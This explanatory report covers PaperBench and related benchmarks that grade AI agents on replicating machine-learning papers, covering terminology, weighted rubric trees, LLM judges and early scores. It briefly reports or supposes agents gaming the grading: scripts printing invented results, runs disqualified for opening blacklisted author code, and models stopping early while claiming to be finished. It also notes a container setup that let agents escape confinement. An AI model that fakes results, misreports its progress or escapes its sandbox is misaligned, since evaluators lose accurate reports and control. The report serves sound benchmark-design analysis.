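# Rubric-based benchmarks for AI research replication: what it means to reproduce a paper and how graders weigh its parts

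## Reproducing a paper and grading the attempt

A research replication benchmark tests whether an AI agent, a language model that can write and run code by itself, can rebuild the work in a published scientific paper. The agent receives the paper and a computer. A grader then checks the attempt against a rubric, a list of requirements weighted by importance, and adds up the credit. In April 2025, OpenAI released *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which divides the work of replicating 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning into 8,316 requirements that a grader can pass or fail one by one.

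AI developers have a practical interest in the result because an agent that can rebuild recent research without help could speed up the development of further AI systems. Starace and colleagues propose their benchmark as a measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the final percentage depends on how people defined replication and weighted each part of the job before any agent started work.

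### Three ways to check a paper

Suppose a paper reports a new training method that raises an image classifier's accuracy from 90% to 93%. A sceptical reader could download the authors' code and data and run them again. She could write her own program from the paper's description, without using the authors' code, and train a classifier on the same images. Or she could gather new images and test whether the method still helps.

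These checks catch different faults. Rerunning the published code establishes that it yields the published numbers, but it also repeats any bug in the code. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, encountered this objection when NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began asking authors for their code in 2019, and they acknowledged the value of writing an algorithm afresh from its description. Rebuilding a method this way tests whether the paper describes it in enough detail. New data shows whether the finding was a quirk of the original sample. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes a trade-off between these checks. The same code on the same data is more likely to return the same result, which may still be wrong. Agreement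 between independently written programs on different data is harder to get but gives more confidence that the technique works in general.

Researchers use two words, reproduction and replication, for these three checks and have never agreed on which word applies to which check. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and reserves replicability for new studies that collect their own data. Neither term covers writing new code and running it on the original data. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) describes a similar problem that Patil and colleagues encountered in 2016. A team found the original code and data incomplete or incorrect, wrote its own code and matched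 the original results, but its work still did not meet Patil and colleagues' definition of reproducibility.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to computing papers whose results other people have confirmed. From 2016, it called a result "replicated" if a second team obtained it using the original authors' materials, and "reproduced" if the team built everything itself. ACM swapped the two terms in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) to match usage in other sciences.

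Machine-learning researchers have added their own terms. Pineau and colleagues call a result "robust" if it survives reimplementation on the same data. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, used "independent reproducibility" for reimplementing a paper without its authors' code. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, classified that same study under "replicability" instead. Desai and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 34 definitions of these and related terms, which concluded that there is no agreed definition.

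| | Rerunning the authors' code | Rebuilding from the text, same data | Testing with new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | reproducibility | no term | replicability |
| ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | replication | reproduction | no separate term |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproduction | replication | no separate term |
| Pineau and colleagues | reproducible | robust | replicable |
| Raff and colleagues | reproducibility | replicability | replicability, or adaptability if the code is the authors' own |
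| Desai and colleagues | dependent reproducibility | independent reproducibility | direct replicability |

From here on, this report follows ACM's current usage. Reproduction means rerunning existing code and data to see whether the same results appear. Replication means rebuilding a paper's experiments from its text, without the authors' code, and checking whether the findings hold. Testing a claim on new data is described in those words. PaperBench mostly fits this usage, but it credits an agent with replicating a result only if the agent's own finished code can "reproduce" it on a fresh machine. PaperBench therefore also uses reproduction to mean a step within replication. This report calls that step a clean rerun.

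### What the text leaves out

Replicating a paper from its text is hard even for skilled researchers, because the text leaves out much of what was done. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) write in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that "a paper lossily compresses the research that led to a discovery". Months of choices are reduced to perhaps ten pages. Authors often omit hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training begins, such as how large a correction is made to the model after each batch of examples. They may also omit how they cleaned the data, which examples they held back for testing, or when they stopped training. Anyone who wants to run the experiment has to fill these gaps, and two careful readers can fill them differently.

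The best-known attempt to measure how often papers can be reproduced predates AI agents. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff, a machine-learning researcher, tried to implement 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If the authors claimed a speed-up of 700 times and he saw 300, he accepted it as the same order of magnitude. If they ranked their method against rivals, at least 90% of the rankings had to agree. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. These rules amount to a crude rubric without weights, since a paper's central finding and a minor claim count equally toward the 75%.

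Raff kept no log of why he failed to replicate the other 93 papers. From memory, he blamed ambiguous notation, skipped steps, equations whose derivatives the reader had to work out, and missing hyperparameters or similar details that looked minor but made a big difference. His statistics loosely support this account. Papers that specified their hyperparameters replicated more often, as did readable papers, and he replicated every paper in his top class for readability. The readability finding is close to circular, because he measured readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he had a more or less complete implementation.

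Raff sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He went on to reproduce 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. Taken at face value, this suggests that the papers left out information their authors had. Pineau and colleagues accept that machine learning may have a reporting problem more than a replication problem, but they caution that authors who knew their results were sound may have been readier to reply. The study has other limitations. Raff did all the implementing himself and picked papers that interested him. Many of them described well-known algorithms that he wanted for his own software library and could look up in lecture notes. His 63.5% success rate therefore depends partly on his own abilities and choices, as well as on the papers.

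Unlike Raff, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, did not contact the original authors, because they held that the documentation should contain everything necessary. They selected 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight whose data or hardware they could not get, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the remaining 22. They fully or partly reproduced half of these. The rate was 86% where the original authors had shared code and data, and 33% where they had shared only data. The team also logged each obstacle as it arose, which Raff had not done. Ambiguous descriptions of the implementation came up 12 times, ambiguous descriptions of the experiment seven times, and unstated settings six times. In four cases the original authors had not explained how they split the data into training and test sets. The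 samples behind the two percentages are small, and the 40-hour limit was a recorded reason for stopping in 12 of the 22 attempts, so some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with another week.

Even when a paper describes its method completely, a replication can produce different results by chance. Semmelrock and colleagues explain that results can vary between runs with identical code, data and hyperparameters, because training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. Researchers can fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, but this works reliably only when the program does not run in parallel on graphics processors, which is how most large models train. Different hardware, or a different version of the same software library, can also change the results. Desai and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which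 16 training runs of LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, shared all their hyperparameters and ended with accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%. That case is extreme, but if a paper had reported the best of those runs, a replicator with perfect instructions could have gotten the worst. Some researchers do publish the best of many runs, a practice that Semmelrock and colleagues list among the barriers to reproducibility, and graders should expect an honest replication of such a paper to fall short of the published figure.

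Someone therefore has to decide how close a replication must come to the original. The review by Semmelrock and colleagues reports a scale with three degrees. In the image classifier example, a replication that goes from 90% to 92.8% has nearly the same outcome as the original. One that goes from 84% to 87% has a different outcome but supports the same analysis, since the new method still scores three points higher. At the loosest degree, both the outcome and the analysis may differ as long as the researcher reaches the same interpretation. Benchmark designers choose different places on this scale. According to PaperBench's instructions to agents, graders will look for the general trends of the original paper and allow a reasonable margin of error. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) is nearer the strict end. This benchmark fixes one number per paper in advance, such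 as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, and the agent must come within a stated tolerance of it.

RECLAIM also offers recent evidence of how missing materials affect an agent's success. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference by which materials had been released, and they use "reproduce" for all three of the resulting tasks. The best of four agents recovered the chosen result for 41% of the papers when code, data and trained models were all available. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code from the paper. The groups contain different papers, so some of the decline may come from harder subjects, and none of the four agents ran on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Gaps in the text cannot fully explain the failures, because the agents failed on most papers even when they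 had everything they needed. Such gaps do exist, though, as only 20 of the 100 papers gave a usable figure for how much computing the experiment required.

One response is to make the agent record its guesses. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) has the agent treat every omitted detail of preprocessing, architecture or optimization as a hypothesis to test and document. The agent may not mark a result as matched while a detail it needs is unavailable. PaperBench instead gives the agent an addendum to each paper with clarifications from the paper's authors, which provides some of the information that Raff had to request by email.

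### Turning an attempt into a score

Raff gave only yes-or-no verdicts. These are too coarse for testing AI agents, because an agent that implemented a method correctly but ran out of time would get the same zero as one that wrote nothing. Rubrics are meant to give credit for the work an agent did finish.

Each rubric in PaperBench is a tree of requirements. The root requirement is that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced. The level below has a separate requirement for each main contribution, and these are broken into components until the requirements are small enough for a grader to check directly. These smallest requirements are called leaves. The requirement directly above a group of others is their parent, and the members of the group are siblings. Every requirement has a weight, a number that gives its importance relative to its siblings. Starace and colleagues state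 that the weight reflects importance to the paper and need not match how hard the requirement is to meet.

A language model, called the judge, usually grades the leaves by comparing the attempt with the rubric, because human grading is slow. Starace and colleagues found that a human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at one paper. For each leaf, their judge reads the paper, the requirement and the relevant files from the agent's work, and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

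Simple arithmetic does the rest. The score of a parent is the weighted average of the scores of its children: multiply each child's score by its weight, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the weights. For children with weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ and scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ,

parent's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The calculation starts at the nodes just above the leaves and moves up to the root, whose score is the score of the attempt. PaperBench calls this the Replication Score. Only the ratios between sibling nodes' weights matter, so weights of 2 and 1 have the same effect as weights of 20 and 10.

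Take a very small tree. The root has two children, a method node with a weight of 2 and a results node with a weight of 1. The method node has two leaves of equal weight, say "the model is correct" and "the training procedure is correct", and the results node is itself a leaf. An agent gets the model right and the training procedure wrong, yet its results agree with the paper. The method node scores 0.5 and the results node scores 1, so the root scores

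(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 3 = 0.67

A second agent might get both parts of the method right but fail to obtain the results. Its score would be (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3, which is again 0.67. The two attempts achieve different things, and many scientists would say that only one of them, or neither, had replicated the paper. They get the same weighted average because credit for one requirement can make up for failure on another, and no requirement is a condition for getting credit on the rest.

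The score also depends on how the designer set the weights. If the designer had given the method a weight of 1 and the results a weight of 2, the first agent would have scored 0.83 and the second 0.33 for the same work. The effect is harder to see in a full-sized tree, because a leaf's effective weight, its share of the final score, depends on its own weight and every weight above it. Starace and colleagues had an author of each paper help decide what mattered in it, but they still describe other possible rubrics for the same papers as "no less valid".

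### Counting the letter r

PaperBench uses a finer division than the small tree's split between method and results. To explain it to agents, Starace and colleagues include a toy paper in their instructions. In the toy paper, a Python script counts the letter r in the word "strawberry" and finds three. The sample submission has a short program that counts the letter and saves the answer to a file, and a second script that installs Python and runs the program. After the agent finishes, the graders copy its work to a fresh machine and run the second script. They then check whether the program correctly implements the count, whether the second script ran it, and whether the output file contains a 3.

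Each of these can fail while another succeeds. An agent might write a correct counting program but forget to call it from the second script, so nothing runs and there is no result to compare. It might write a program that runs without errors but counts each different letter only once, and so reports a single r. Or it might write a program that prints a 3 without counting, so the output matches the paper but nothing has been replicated. If the agent types a 3 into a file by hand while working, that file does not count as a result, because the judge looks only at output from the clean rerun.

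PaperBench's rubrics have three kinds of leaf. For a Code Development leaf, the grader checks whether the source code appears to contain a correct implementation; for an Execution leaf, whether the relevant part ran; and for a Result Match leaf, whether the output agrees with the paper. Starace and colleagues concede that in principle one kind might be enough. A rubric of only Result Match leaves would be faithful to the idea of replication, which means matching the results, but most attempts would then score close to zero and small improvements would not show. A rubric of only Code Development leaves would also suffice if a reader could be certain that code was correct without running it, but in practice no reader can.

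Even the one-sentence strawberry paper doesn't mention that the model program converts the word to lower case before counting. This makes no difference for "strawberry", but for "Raspberry" a program without that step would count two r's instead of three. A replicator who had only the text couldn't know which count the authors intended.

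## PaperBench: agreeing with authors on what counts

A replicator who can't tell from a paper whether to count capital letters could ask the person who wrote it. Starace and colleagues applied this idea in PaperBench by recruiting an author of each of its 20 papers. Together they worked out which details mattered, how much they mattered and what the paper had left out. The resulting documents define a faithful replication of each paper, so every PaperBench score depends on them.

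### From a conference to 20 papers

The team began with the Spotlight and Oral papers of ICML 2024, the minority of accepted papers that the conference highlights. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, did the first round of filtering using a series of prompts.

To keep replication practical, PaperBench excluded papers that needed training across several computers, new data from human participants or annotators, or closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Any outside data or service had to be easy to get, unless a replicator could replace it or leave it out and still have an interesting paper to work on. Each paper had to describe its method in enough detail for a reader to rebuild it from the text. It also had to contain at least one substantial experiment that took real engineering work to repeat, which ruled out position papers, pure theory and papers presenting a software library.

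One of the team's filters excluded a paper if 75% or more of its authors had affiliations that made their cooperation unlikely, because of constraints on working with commercial labs or with certain countries.

The team picked papers at random from those that remained, read each one to catch anything GPT-4o had missed, and wrote to authors until 20 had agreed to help, approaching 42 in all. Starace and colleagues do not say how many of the other 22 refused and how many never answered. Some of the 42 may have been co-authors of the same paper, so the share of papers lost at this stage could be smaller than 22 in 42.

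The 20 papers cover varied topics, including how to shrink language models while fine-tuning them, why neural networks that solve physics equations are hard to train, and how to predict which examples a language model will forget when someone corrects its errors. But the team filtered out work done inside commercial labs, on large clusters of machines, or with closed models. Frontier work mostly happens under those conditions, so the filters make the benchmark less useful as a warning of faster AI development. A high score on PaperBench shows that an agent can rebuild research of the size that a university group does on one machine, and it is only indirect evidence about frontier work. The team had little choice about most of these filters, because nobody could afford to rerun a cluster-sized experiment for every attempt by every agent, and the team could only write a rubric with an author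 who was free to discuss the work.

The filter on closed models seems to have had exceptions. Agents get $1,000 of OpenAI credit in case a paper's experiments use the company's fine-tuning service, and one of the 20 papers presents a method for adapting "black-box" language models, whose inner workings the user can't see. Such a paper could presumably pass the filter because an open model can replace the closed one.

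### Writing a rubric with one author

Two research engineers drafted each rubric. Their colleagues reviewed its structure and content over several rounds before one of the paper's original authors saw it. The author, working under a formal agreement, checked the rubric for errors and gave expert advice. This stage often took several more rounds because the engineers had questions about ambiguous passages in the paper's methods or results. The process ended with a final sign-off.

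The acknowledgements in the PaperBench paper list the authors who helped, and the reference list shows where each one comes in the author order. Thirteen of the 20 papers had help from their first author, three from their second and four from their last. In machine learning, the first author has usually run most of the experiments, and the last author usually leads the group. So for most of the papers, the engineers were probably talking to the person who knew the code best. For the others, they may have learned more about why the work mattered than about details such as how the learning rate was set.

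Starace and colleagues estimate that each rubric and its addendum took "many tens of hours" of labour on average. If each took 50 hours, the 20 papers would take 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work for one person. The team also found it hard to train other people to write good enough rubrics. They found o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024, very useful for understanding and summarizing a paper. But no model they tried could reliably write a rubric from start to finish, and people found long machine-written rubrics tedious to check and correct.

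The author's clarifications went into the addendum, which can also declare parts of the paper out of scope. The agent and the judge both read this addendum, but the judge also reads a second one that the agent never sees. The second is probably kept separate because some information that helps a grader recognize a correct answer would give the answer away to the agent. But if a requirement depends on something that appears only in the judge's addendum, an agent can fail it without having had a chance to get it right.

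No one has published a count of such requirements, but there is indirect evidence of how much of the rubrics comes from outside a paper's running text. *RePro* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts a checklist of implementation details from a paper, then corrects its code against that list. On average, these checklists covered 79% of the code requirements in PaperBench's rubrics. The missing 21% came mainly from figures or from information supplied separately from the main text. This suggests that a replicator who had only the words of the paper would miss roughly a fifth of what the graders check. Those requirements aren't necessarily unfair, since an agent can look at the figures in the PDF and read the ordinary addendum.

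Conversely, about 40% of the items on the automatic checklists had no counterpart in PaperBench's rubrics. Many of these were basic definitions and formulas that the system had copied from the paper. The engineers and authors could have required every equation, but they decided that many were background. A language model matched the items, so the percentages in this comparison are rough.

### One rubric from root to leaf

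Starace and colleagues print part of the rubric for a paper on reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Normally each new task needs new training. In that paper, *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a single agent on a wide variety of randomly generated reward functions, which set how much reward each situation earns. A network called an encoder condenses examples of a task's rewards into a short code, and the agent acts according to that code. For a new task, the encoder produces a new code and the agent can start at once.

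The rubric breaks this paper down as follows, with FRE standing for functional reward encoding:

- The paper "has been reproduced" (the root).
  - The necessary methods are in place (weight 3).
    - The FRE model architecture is in place.
      - The encoder-decoder network is in place.
        - The encoder network is in place.
          - The encoder sorts each reward into one of 32 bins by a stated formula (a Code Development leaf, weight 1).

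The formula in the leaf rescales the reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 32 and rounds down. A rescaled reward of 0.7 becomes 22.4 and goes into bin 22. The judge grades the leaf by looking for code that does this calculation.

This is a very fine detail. A replicator who used 64 bins instead of 32 would fail the leaf even if the finished agent performed just as well. The right line of code would pass even if the program crashed before reaching it, because other leaves check execution. PaperBench's definition of faithful replication therefore covers how the authors did the work as well as what they found. An author would know whether the number 32 is essential to the method or was chosen arbitrarily, but two outside engineers would not.

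Even this leaf has a gap. Rounding down puts every reward below 1 into one of 32 bins, numbered 0 to 31, but a reward of exactly 1 becomes 32 and needs a 33rd bin. A working program has to handle that case, most simply by putting the top value into bin 31. A judge who took the wording literally could mark that program wrong, though a reasonable judge wouldn't. Several rounds of review by engineers and an author can still leave something for the grader to interpret.

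An agent can lose credit for correct work when a rubric's leaves are too specific. Zhou and colleagues looked into why their system did worse than an earlier one on a PaperBench paper about how well image classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures. One requirement was to load frozen features, the numbers a pretrained model uses internally to represent an image. Their program got these through a function named for feature extraction, and the judge failed it for not accessing a particular layer of the network by name. Zhou and colleagues consider the two versions equivalent and blame the combination of a single fixed rubric and a language model as grader. They had an interest in explaining away a bad result, and their system caused part of the loss itself. Its test script ran on only one of the datasets it had loaded, so it repeatedly failed the same checks for the others. Still, programmers who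 understand a method equally well often write it differently, and an author who helps with a rubric knows one version much better than the rest.

In the printed rubric, later branches also depend on earlier ones. A branch for setting up the datasets and environments comes before the branch for the methods, and requirements about results come after the methods that produce them. But the rubric does not record which earlier requirement a later one depends on, and the score ignores the order. Starace and colleagues would ideally have specified these dependencies and suggest that future rubrics do so.

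### What the agent has to do

In the main experiments, an agent got the paper, the addendum and a page or two of instructions, but not the rubric. It was told to replicate as many of the paper's core contributions as it could in the time available, using its own judgment about which parts were more important. It was also told that it would receive partial credit, weighted by importance to the paper's main contributions. Part of the test is therefore to guess what the author and the engineers agreed was important. An agent could do excellent work on a side experiment and get little credit for it.

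PaperBench excludes experiments that appear only in a paper's appendix, even if the main text refers to them. The details of an experiment described in the main text stay in scope wherever they appear. If the main text reports a test of a language model and the appendix gives the exact prompt, the agent is responsible for the prompt. This rule makes it easy to tell what is in scope, but where authors put their material often depends on conference page limits. Some move a decisive check to the appendix only because they have run out of space.

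The agent must write its own code for the paper. It may browse the web and download software, but it may not look at the authors' repository or anything else on the paper's blacklist. "From scratch" means without the authors' code, so the agent can still use a good deal of other people's. Frans and colleagues also used other people's code in their paper. They ran code released by an earlier research team to compare their method with two earlier ones. An agent replicating the comparison could download the same code, unless it is on the paper's blacklist.

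The agent submits a folder of source code, at most one gigabyte in size, that includes the script for the clean rerun. The team deletes any file the agent has not formally committed to the folder, then runs the script on a machine with one graphics processor. The judge sees only data files whose timestamps show that they changed after the rerun began. A dishonest script could still print invented numbers during the rerun.

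The instructions allow the script to run for up to seven days, while agents in the main experiments had 12 hours to do everything. An agent can therefore submit a training run that takes longer than its own working time. This leaves room for large experiments, but the agent has to get the program right without seeing it finish, which few human researchers would attempt.

The original setup let agents start fresh containers, or isolated software environments, inside their own, so they could rehearse the clean rerun. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests that hosts a reimplementation of PaperBench, dropped this feature in 2025. Its developers note that it also lets an agent send commands to the computer hosting the test and so escape its confinement, though they acknowledge that OpenAI may have had other safeguards. The reimplementation keeps the clean rerun as a separate step.

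The instructions allow a "reasonable margin of error", but neither they nor the judge's general prompt give a number. Under that prompt, the judge must be strict and decide whether the outcome agrees with the paper's results. How closely they must match depends on the wording of the individual leaf, any details in the addenda, and how the judge interprets both.

### Ten disqualified runs

To enforce the blacklist, Starace and colleagues used a simple program that searches the agents' logs for forbidden terms and saves a few surrounding lines for a person to review. They disqualified 10 of 646 runs and scored them zero. Six of the ten were by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o. Three were attempts at the reward-encoding paper and three at a paper about forgetting in reinforcement learning. The penalties made little difference to the averages, since all three models scored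 below 10% overall.

A text search can find an agent that opens the authors' repository at its known address, but it would miss a copy under another name and can't detect an agent that recalls the code from its training. Nearly all 20 papers have public code, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on it could get credit for recalling what it was supposed to work out. In early 2025 they thought this unlikely to have affected the models they tested, because the papers were so recent. That argument no longer holds for newer models, since the papers came out in mid-2024 and developers have since trained several generations of models on later data.

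Memory alone would not earn full marks, however, because even the authors' repositories are not expected to score 100%. The team found that these were often incomplete or contained bugs. None has the script that PaperBench requires for the clean rerun, so an author who submitted a public repository unchanged would get no credit for execution or results. Adding the script would solve that problem but would not supply the missing experiments. A score of 100% therefore requires more complete work than most authors have released, and the existence of the original code does not prove that anyone can reach it.

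Bugs in the code behind a published number are a harder problem, because a careful replication that follows the text may produce a different number. The rubric treats the published result as correct, so the agent would lose credit even though its own result is right.

### What an author's agreement is worth

Starace and colleagues describe their rubrics as "co-developed" with the papers' authors. Their appendix describes a smaller role for the authors, who verified complete drafts that the engineers had written, and the acknowledgements thank them for helping to "validate" the rubrics. People who review a finished draft tend to correct its errors and leave its structure alone, so an author writing a rubric from scratch might have divided the same paper into quite different branches.

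The OpenAI team says it worked with the papers' authors on "what is important for replication" and on how to weigh the various factors. It doesn't report, in either the first release of April 2025 or the later revision, how often an author changed a weight, how many leaves the authors added or removed, or who decided when an author and an engineer disagreed. Frans is among the authors thanked, but a reader can't tell whether the weight of 3 on the methods in the reward-encoding rubric was his own judgment or a number in the draft that he saw no reason to question.

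Publishing the drafts alongside the final rubrics would answer most of this. It would also help to have two authors of the same paper set the weights separately. The difference between the scores their weights give the same attempt would show how much the result depends on which author the team asked. PaperBench worked with only one author per paper, so it can't make this comparison.

There is still a strong case for involving authors. They know things that can't be learned from the paper, as Raff's experience with emailed questions suggested. An author can tell the engineers that they have misread an equation, so that the rubric doesn't penalize every agent that reads it correctly. An author who spent months on the research is also better placed to decide what the paper's main contribution is than two engineers who have spent a few days with it.

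The objection is that authors are judging their own work. People tend to think the clever part of their work is the important part, while a sceptical reader may care more about whether the authors tested rival methods fairly. Authors are also the people least likely to suspect that a headline result comes from a bug or a lucky run. PaperBench has no step where someone outside the collaboration reruns the experiment to check the published number, so the rubric relies on the author's confidence in it.

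How much an author's bias matters depends on how the scores are used. Comparing agents is fairly safe because they all face the same rubric, so the bias does not obviously favour one over another, though it could if one were better at the parts the author overrates. It is less safe to read the percentage as the share of a paper that an agent can replicate, and a threshold in a safety framework would depend on that reading. Starace and colleagues concede that other rubrics would be "no less valid", and those rubrics could give the same work a different percentage. They brought in the authors because the task of replicating a paper is underspecified, and the authors' choices settled what counts as replication only for grading.

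Researchers who agree to go through their paper line by line with engineers from OpenAI are probably more confident in their results than those who decline, and more likely to have kept good records. Pineau and colleagues raised the same suspicion about the authors who answered Raff's emails. If it is right, PaperBench's papers are easier to replicate than typical ICML papers, and the addenda make them easier still. An agent that does well on them could do noticeably worse on papers whose authors no longer answer questions. The engineers could have drafted rubrics for some of those papers from the text alone, but no one could have told them what the text left out.

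## PaperBench: what the weights reward

Once an author had approved a rubric, its weights determined how much credit an agent could get for each part of the replication. PaperBench gives credit for writing the right code, running it and getting the paper's results. In the first tests, in early 2025, agents earned almost all their credit for writing code.

### Three leaves from one paper

Starace and colleagues illustrate each of the three kinds of leaf with a requirement from the paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget. The Code Development leaf requires code that runs a particular language model on a test dataset and accepts only answers that match exactly. The Execution leaf requires the clean rerun to have tested one version of the forecasting method on every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning setup in one of the paper's tables, and to have saved the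 F1 scores, which measure accuracy by penalizing both false alarms and misses. The Result Match leaf requires the saved scores to show that this version, which lacks a component called the frequency prior, does worse on average in every setup.

This Result Match leaf contains no number, so an agent whose F1 scores were all ten points below the published ones could still pass it, as long as removing the component lowered its scores.

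The judge receives different files for each kind of leaf. For Code Development, it gets the documentation, the source code and the script that starts the clean rerun. For Execution, it also gets the log of the rerun. For Result Match, it gets the documentation, the script, the log and the files that the rerun produced, but no source code. A judge grading a table of F1 scores therefore can't check whether the program calculated them. If a Python file wrote plausible numbers into the table, the agent could pass the Result Match leaf and lose credit only on the leaves about code and execution.

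Execution leaves cover the step between writing the code and matching the paper's results. PaperBench attaches several of them to a typical result so that an agent can earn credit for each experiment it runs, even if its final results don't match the paper's.

The 2025 scores support the designers' decision not to grade results alone. Within the 12-hour limit, every agent scored below 1% on Result Match leaves, so a results-only rubric would barely have distinguished the best agent from the worst. But partial credit also changes what the benchmark measures. Unfinished code may be useful to a researcher who can fix it but of very little use to someone who wants to know whether the paper's findings hold, so the two would want different weights.

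### How much one leaf counts

Starace and colleagues set the weights by importance rather than difficulty, to reward agents that do the important parts first. A score of 50% therefore may not represent half the work. An agent might reach 50% in an hour by writing the central algorithm, then need weeks for the remaining experiments.

Weights based on the hours a skilled person needs might be more informative than weights based on importance for estimating how much research labour AI could take over. But tasks that take a person a long time can be quick for an AI agent, and the set of such tasks changes with each new model. A requirement's importance to a 2024 paper is more stable.

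To find a leaf's share of the whole score, start with the formula for its parent's score. Substituting that into the formula for the next parent up, and repeating this to the root, turns the Replication Score into one sum over all the leaves:

Replication Score = E₁s₁ + E₂s₂ + … + Eₙsₙ

Here s is 1 for a leaf that passes and 0 for one that fails, and E is the leaf's effective weight. Each step down the tree contributes one fraction to E. If the path from the root to the leaf passes through nodes with weights w₁, w₂, …, wₖ, the last being the leaf itself, and S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ are the total weights of each node together with its siblings, then

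E = (w₁/S₁) × (w₂/S₂) × … × (wₖ/Sₖ)

The effective weights of all the leaves add up to 1.

Suppose the root has two children, and every leaf has a weight of 1. The first child has a weight of 3 and contains 4 leaves, and the second has a weight of 1 and contains 100 leaves. Each leaf under the first child has an effective weight of 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875, and each leaf under the second has 1/4 × 1/100 = 0.0025. A leaf under the first child therefore counts 75 times as much as one under the second, although the children's weights differ only by a factor of 3. An agent that passed only the 4 leaves under the first child would score 75% while meeting 4 of 104 requirements.

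The number of leaves under a node depends partly on how long its requirement takes to check. The engineers kept dividing a requirement until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each piece in less than 15 minutes. An experiment repeated on many datasets can therefore produce dozens of leaves, while a line of code central to the method produces only one. Splitting a requirement into more leaves reduces each leaf's share of the score but not the requirement's total share, so the number of leaves is a poor guide to what PaperBench rewards.

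### Where the 8,316 leaves are

The table below totals the counts that Starace and colleagues give for each rubric. The last row shows each kind's share of a paper's leaves, averaged over the 20 papers.

| | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 3,674 | 4,076 | 566 |
| Share of all leaves | 44% | 49% | 7% |
| Average share within a paper | 53% | 33% | 14% |

Execution leaves are the largest group overall mostly because of the paper on neural networks that solve physics equations. Of the 1,963 leaves in its rubric, 1,815 are Execution leaves, presumably because the authors trained networks under many settings. Without this paper, Execution would make up 36% of the leaves and Code Development 56%.

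PaperBench averages the scores of its 20 papers, so each one counts for 5% of the final score. The physics paper supplies almost a quarter of all the leaves, but it counts no more than a paper on generative models whose rubric has only 69. On average, a leaf in the smaller rubric counts 28 times as much toward the final score.

The mix of leaf types also varies widely between papers. In the forgetting paper's rubric, 872 of 921 leaves concern code. For a paper on adapting image generators to small datasets, 71 of 172 leaves concern results, the highest proportion among the 20 papers. If the weights roughly follow these counts, an agent that writes good code but never finishes its experiments would score far better on the first paper than on the second.

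### The first scores

Starace and colleagues tested six models on all 20 papers, with three runs per paper of up to 12 hours each. They connected each model to a simple program called BasicAgent, which let it run commands, write Python, read files and browse the web until it ended the run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024, averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%, and the other four scored between 2.6% and 6.0%.

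Every model except Claude often stopped early, reporting that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Most of these models justified stopping by writing that their instructions called for only a partial replication. The team then built a second program, IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop and told the model to take only the next step each time. o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%, so the choice of program determined which model came first. The team suspects that the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's reasoning models, and that Claude might have come out ahead again if the only change had been to prevent it from finishing early.

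Scores also varied a lot between runs of the same agent. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini, running in IterativeAgent, scored 68%, 54% and 14% in three attempts at one paper. Averaging 60 runs removes much of this noise from the overall scores, but one run on one paper is poor evidence of what a model can do.

The next table breaks down the main scores by kind of leaf. The last column is an estimate of how much of the rubrics' weight was on code, and the next subsection explains the calculation.

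| | Overall | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Estimated weight on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 57–59% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 54–68% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 51–56% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 40–51% |

The agents wrote a fair amount of acceptable code but rarely got it to run as a complete experiment. PaperBench allowed each clean rerun up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. That is probably too short for most of the training these papers describe. Many scripts must have crashed, left out the main experiments or run only a small version of them.

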